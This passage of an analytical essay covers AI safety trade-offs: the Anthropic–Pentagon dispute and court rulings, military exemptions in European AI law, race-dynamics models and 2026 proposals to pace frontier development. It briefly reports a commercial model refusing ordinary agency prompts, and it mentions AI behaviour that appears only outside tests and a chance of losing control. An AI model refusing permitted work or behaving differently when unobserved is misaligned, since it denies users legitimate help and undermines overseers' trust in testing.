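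These two limits existed only in the contract, so deleting them would have left the model unchanged. They were even easier to separate from the product than a scrubber is from a power plant. Anthropic also had almost no way to check whether the Pentagon was following them, because it can't read the Pentagon's prompts. Nor can it alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 the defence secretary (now titled secretary of war), Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI include similar wording. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply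 Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

### What each side argued

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this work dependably and that mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that a promise to stay within the law would not be enough, because AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

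The Pentagon argued that a company must not hold a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, also wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation. In it he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. According to Michael, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

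The complaint about real-time exceptions is reasonable, because an officer in combat can't be expected to wait for a supplier to answer the phone. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more broadly that a supplier's power to withhold or change critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. A fellow of the institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

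The fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off was unfounded, because the company has no access to installed models. Government lawyers stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic explained this, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. That risk is harder to dismiss, because testers can miss behaviour that appears only outside tests. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque model.

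### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws, each with its own process for court challenges, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The laws define a supply-chain risk in similar terms, but the differences mattered.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
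| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as hacking, not openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Michael's memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before he called Anthropic a danger to it. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed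 Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin added that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, and her ruling does not require it to buy Claude.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The D.C. Circuit then upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

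Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found ample support for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a recent dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority applied the 2018 law to these facts. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. Neither word requires a bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon had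 acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions about regulating AI.

Judge Henderson dissented, concluding from the same list of verbs and the law's legislative history that the law is aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a definite risk, not just a possible one.

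The courts disagreed about the government's motive as well as the law, and each account fits part of what the government did. Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, which supports the majority's account. But a dispute over a contract term does not explain why a housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for civilian work. Those broader measures look like punishment, though the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

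### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The company also argued that the Pentagon had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

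In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November, and no order had been reported by early December.

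The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stands for now. MeriTalk reported after the April order that Anthropic couldn't take part in Pentagon contracts and contractors couldn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but other agencies could use it, and so could contractors in their other work. Later rulings do not seem to have changed this.

Anthropic estimated that the original measures, if fully enforced, would have cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, much more than its $200 million agreement was worth. Another supplier thinking of keeping a similar limit has to consider that risk as well as the lost contract.

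### Limits on use and weaker models

The Pentagon wanted the same Claude without two contract clauses, and Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting. Because the Pentagon never had to choose between a safer, weaker model and a stronger one, the case is only indirect evidence about how a military would respond to a capability penalty.

The Pentagon had also worked under these two limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, according to the company, had only praise for Claude's performance. It seems to have objected to a supplier setting the limit more than to any mission it had to give up. A limit that the military chose for itself, as when the Air Force accepted a bulkier explosive in its bombs, would not raise this problem.

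Michael's "very close" email suggests that the Pentagon might have accepted some compromise wording, though it isn't clear how much of either limit would have survived. The Pentagon could also manage without Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Nobody knows what the Pentagon would have done if every supplier had kept the same two limits.

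The majority's reasoning may matter more for safer designs than the dispute itself, because Katsas relied on restrictions built into Claude as well as those in the contract. In one incident behind this argument, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin saw no sign that anyone at the agency thought the refusals were malicious. The refusals were the same kind of capability penalty that Fable 5's classifiers impose on biologists.

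If a supplier's motive is irrelevant, a model that openly declines some government requests for safety reasons could count as a supply-chain risk. The majority did not go that far, since it also considered the contract dispute. But a developer that sells to the Pentagon now has a reason to remove safety training that causes refusals, and the ruling provides no clear test for how much refusal would make a model a supply-chain risk.

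### Laws that leave the military out

Anthropic is a company, so its dispute with the Pentagon doesn't show whether lawmakers would restrict their own armed forces. Two of the most important AI agreements in Europe exclude armed forces, so they don't settle the question either.

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts any AI system sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so it covers a private contractor building a targeting system as well as the army that ordered it. The article also preserves member states' powers over national security.

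The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes. According to the Act's preamble, a company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, as must anyone who uses a military system for policing. The developer of a general-purpose model therefore can't avoid its duties in the civilian market by also selling to the military. The army can, however, use a separate version with the safeguards removed, and Claude Gov shows that a developer can make such a version without much difficulty.

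The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a country need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. A government could still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies, but a separate paragraph excludes national defence from the treaty altogether.

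These exclusions are broader than the environmental exemptions, which mostly require a president to make a finding and renew it every year or two. A European defence ministry needs no finding. A chemical company can't claim the exclusions simply by arguing that the army needs its products, which is an advantage over the American air-pollution exemptions. But because of the exclusions, neither law will show whether a government would accept a capability penalty in its own weapons.

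### A government that asked for restraint

Security agencies sometimes want AI companies to do less. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

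In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The request shows that a government can see a powerful AI ability as a danger and ask for less of it, even when the ability has obvious intelligence value. It is still a limited counter-example, because the companies could decline the request and the small team would have let the agency stay close to the research. Such restraint, like the export limits on encryption in the 1990s, would probably have placed little burden on the government's own agencies.

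Secrecy may not last long either. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser wants researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully but opposes slowing the research, because defenders need it to replace vulnerable encryption before someone else finds the same attack.

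## When rivals can bear a capability penalty together

Anthropic opposed the Pentagon alone, whereas American carmakers shared the disadvantage of weak engines in the early 1970s. Several 2026 proposals would have AI companies share a capability penalty in the same way, and researchers have modeled when such an arrangement holds.

### Two firms and a fine

Suppose two equally good AI companies compete for a prize worth 100. Both use a safe design that makes their systems less capable. Each wins half the time, so each can expect 50. If one company drops the safe design, it wins 70% of the time and can expect 70, which leaves its rival with 30. The rival can then get back to 50 by dropping the design too. Both then have the same expected winnings as at the start, but neither system is safe. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

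Dropping the design gains a company 20 whatever its rival does. A rule deters this only if

chance of detection × fine > 20

If inspectors catch half of all cheats, any fine above 40 deters cheating. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 200, twice the value of the prize, and a company may not be able to pay it. If the most a regulator can do is take the prize away from a cheat who has won it, the cheat expects 70 × (1 − chance of detection), which falls below 50 only when inspectors catch more than 29% of cheats.

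A rival that ignores the rule changes the problem in a less obvious way. If an unrestricted company has a strength of 7, a safe one has a strength of 3, and each company's chance of winning is its share of the total strength, their chances are the 70% and 30% given above. The table adds such a rival as a third company.

| Company outside the rule | Each covered company expects, if both comply | If both drop the safe design | Gain from dropping it alone |
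|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Equally able (strength 7) | 23 | 33 | 18 |
| Far behind (strength 1) | 43 | 47 | 21 |
| Equally able, after research raises the safe design to 6 | 32 | 33 | 3 |

The outsider hardly affects the temptation to cheat, so the same fine still works, but it does affect whether the covered companies want the rule. Without an outsider, they lose nothing by complying together. If the outsider is equally able, each company loses about 10 of the 33 it could otherwise expect, and the unsafe outsider wins more than half the time. The companies then have good reason to lobby against the rule. They lose much less if the outsider is far behind, as many open-weight developers are.

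Research can ease both problems by making the safe design nearly as strong as the unsafe one. A company that cheats alone then gains only 3, and each covered company loses about 2 to an outsider. At one-in-ten detection, a fine of about 35 would be enough to deter cheating, compared with about 180 before.

### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of this kind is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between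 teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster to a losing team.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team settles on

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or on full safety if the formula gives more than 1. A tiny cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The formula is the point where the two effects balance.

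Setting μ to 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk here, though extra teams can lower it when information is private and μ is high. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety.

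This would be a problem for any policy that relies on inspection, but it doesn't seem to hold in general. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which publishing capabilities lowers the risk, unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

The result rests mainly on the assumption that each unit of safety always lowers a team's score by one unit. The parameter μ determines how much this loss matters. When μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If μ is at least *e* × *n*, teams with no information choose full safety without any rule requiring it. When μ is near zero, they take no precautions. The outcome therefore depends on how large the capability penalty is relative to the other differences between rivals.

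The teams also can't make binding promises, although doing so would benefit them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with each team's average payoff. For two bitter enemies at μ = 1, that payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both stayed fully safe. A windfall clause, under which a developer promises to share extreme profits, should work much like lower enmity, because the loser would be less badly off.

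### When dearer computing makes AI safer

Jensen and colleagues model companies that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is proportional to the computing devoted to it, raised to the power β. Safety, measured as the odds of not causing a disaster, is proportional to its own computing raised to the power α, divided by performance raised to the power θ. They treat θ as the size of the safety tax, which can be zero or negative, for example with self-driving cars, which customers won't buy unless they are safe.

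If a company multiplies all its computing by *c*, its odds of safety change by a factor of *c* to the power (α − θβ). When α and β are both one half, doubling all computing lowers the odds of safety by 16% if θ is 1.5 and raises them by 19% if θ is 0.5. So for identical companies, more expensive computing makes the world safer only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on chips could make the world less safe if safety work benefits from scale more than danger grows with it.

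A large enough subsidy to one company also makes disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can make things worse by making the race closer, even when it goes to the somewhat more careful company. These results all depend on the assumption that performance and safety follow power laws in computing, and there is far less evidence for this in safety than in performance. Companies in the model also can't enter or leave the market.

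### A race over months

A newer model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers three labs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to building stronger models. Danger depends on speed, because slower research leaves more time to learn about safety before each new level of ability.

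A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the accumulated danger by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 8.25% a month. If the industry acts as one, the threshold is *r*, or 0.25%, because a common delay doesn't change any lab's odds of winning and the industry takes all of the danger into account, while a single lab takes only a third of it into account.

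| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the common pace, and the others respond | – | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

If only one lab holds back, the benefit is about 27% of what the common rule achieves. Its rivals slow down, but they cut research only from 50% of their computing to 35%. Requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing for safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk of the race only to 54%, because the labs respond by taking more computing from customers and racing harder.

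These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 75% starting risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set κ so that racing labs would spend 50% on research, which means the model can't show that competition drives real labs. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it by 21 points, not 69. The most important assumption is that safety knowledge grows over time. Without it, labs would not slow down even under the common rule, because delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems.

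### A tax that rises and falls

All three models keep the relation between safety and capability fixed. A safety tax function lets it change as the technology advances. The tax at each level of capability is the estimated amount of safety work needed to keep the danger acceptable, divided by the spending on capability.

Suppose total spending on capability doubles three times, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800. If the safety problem has a solution, the safety work needed might rise from 10 to 60 and stay there, so the tax (safety work as a share of capability spending) goes from 10% to 30%, 15% and 7.5%. Fire-resistant building materials are roughly like this. Computer security is more like an ongoing problem, where the work grows with the technology, say from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, and the tax stays at 10%.

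If the capability penalty rises and then falls, rivals should need an agreement most around its peak, and a temporary one may be enough. The loss of fuel economy in American cars followed such a curve and was worst just before the catalytic converter was introduced. But this reasoning applies only if there is a peak and people can see it coming. Nobody knows how hard it will be to align very capable AI, so the size and timing of any peak are very uncertain.

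### The 2026 proposals

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed within days, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask for a pause. In terms of the two-firm example, they wanted better detection before anyone set a fine. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement that progress might have to slow and that no lab could realistically slow down alone.

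White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Amodei called for a slowdown in September and other major developers backed him. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It also does not limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model the race continues as before.

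Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself by making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and connects the gap between the 14-day wait and the proposed one to pressure from investors. The models predict such a gap for a company acting alone.

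Critics thought even the longer wait was too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both waits in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The 14-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Researchers lose little by waiting because they carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the rule is easy to follow but achieves little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the slowdown to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

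A waiting period is easier to check than a model's intentions. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor and start the waiting period that day. A developer that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would face a penalty. The hash proves which file the developer declared, but detecting undeclared models would still depend on auditors and employees inside the company.

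### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. In June, Axios had predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was received coolly outside the company.

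It is reasonable to suspect that shared safety rules favour large developers. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost much the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they weigh more on the small one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually means less risk, and in Gan's, two labs race more slowly than three. A safety argument can therefore be sincere and still favour the leading companies. Gan's common rule maximises the value of the labs and does not account for their customers.

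However, the waiting period is a poor tool for regulatory capture because it would bind whoever has the strongest new model, and that is often Anthropic. Lawmakers could answer much of the accusation of capture by exempting developers well behind the leaders, as annawang's version does. The general compliance duties deserve more suspicion than the waiting period.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

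That June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had described the legal danger. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause closely resembles one. Safety may not be a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because low prices led to dangerous buildings.

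A company that slows down by its own choice has made no agreement, so it runs little legal risk. The suit therefore looks weak if public statements are its only evidence. But a pause that holds needs commitments, inspections and penalties, which are evidence of an agreement in court. A private solution is legally dangerous because it relies on the same detection and fines that solve the two-firm problem.

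A law would remove most of the difficulty, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, but Felstead saw no sign that such a law was coming. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might protect shared safety standards, though it would do less to protect an agreement on speed.

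### Whether to count on coordination

Some people argue that safety methods have to be competitive because coordination will fail. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the United States and China are rationally choosing to minimise the alignment tax, since each fears coming second more than it values waiting. Its evidence is that major labs had closed their safety teams, which is weak support for a claim about two countries. The fear is real, though. Amodei wants a slowdown but rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

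On this view, money should go into shrinking the penalty, as it did with the reworded training examples. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is a more hopeful version, in which good practices attract staff and customers until rivals copy the practices. He reports that other companies become interested in a practice once a few recruits mention it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Such pressure probably works for publishing a risk report, but it seems less likely to work for a system that can't do the customer's job.

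The other school thinks coordination is feasible because only a few companies can train the strongest models, and all of them need enormous amounts of computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American government could require its companies to slow down now, with little preparation. Companies might have to spend 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. The auditor wouldn't need to distinguish safety research from capability research, because a company that passed off capability research as safety research would be funding work that it had to share with its rivals. A stricter version of Amodei's wait would allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

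Its preferred rule is a cap on risk, judged by outside assessors with the same access as employees. Companies under a cap would have a reason to agree on AI methods that are ten times less efficient but safer, since these would lower each company's risk. On Leike's measure this is a tax of 900%, which no company could bear alone. Even a loose cap can matter. The group's example allows each of three companies roughly a 1% chance of losing control each month, which adds up to about a 42% chance over 18 months that at least one of them does.

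Some evidence suggests that a government can quickly restrain a few large developers. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both cases involved released products, which are easier to see than research inside a company, and the restrictions were brief.

American law would not bind foreign developers. The AI Futures Project replies that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker American models to distil and steal from. This argument holds while Chinese companies are behind. If they caught up, the American companies would be in the situation shown in the second row of the table, each giving up about a third of what it could otherwise expect.

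The two schools recommend similar steps and differ more over which to rely on. A smaller penalty makes any agreement easier to enforce, and an agreement gives researchers time to shrink the penalty. Coordination on training new models looks realistic among a handful of American companies, if Congress makes it compulsory. For weights that anyone can download, there is no comparable group of companies to bind, so a safe design has to perform nearly as well as an unsafe one.
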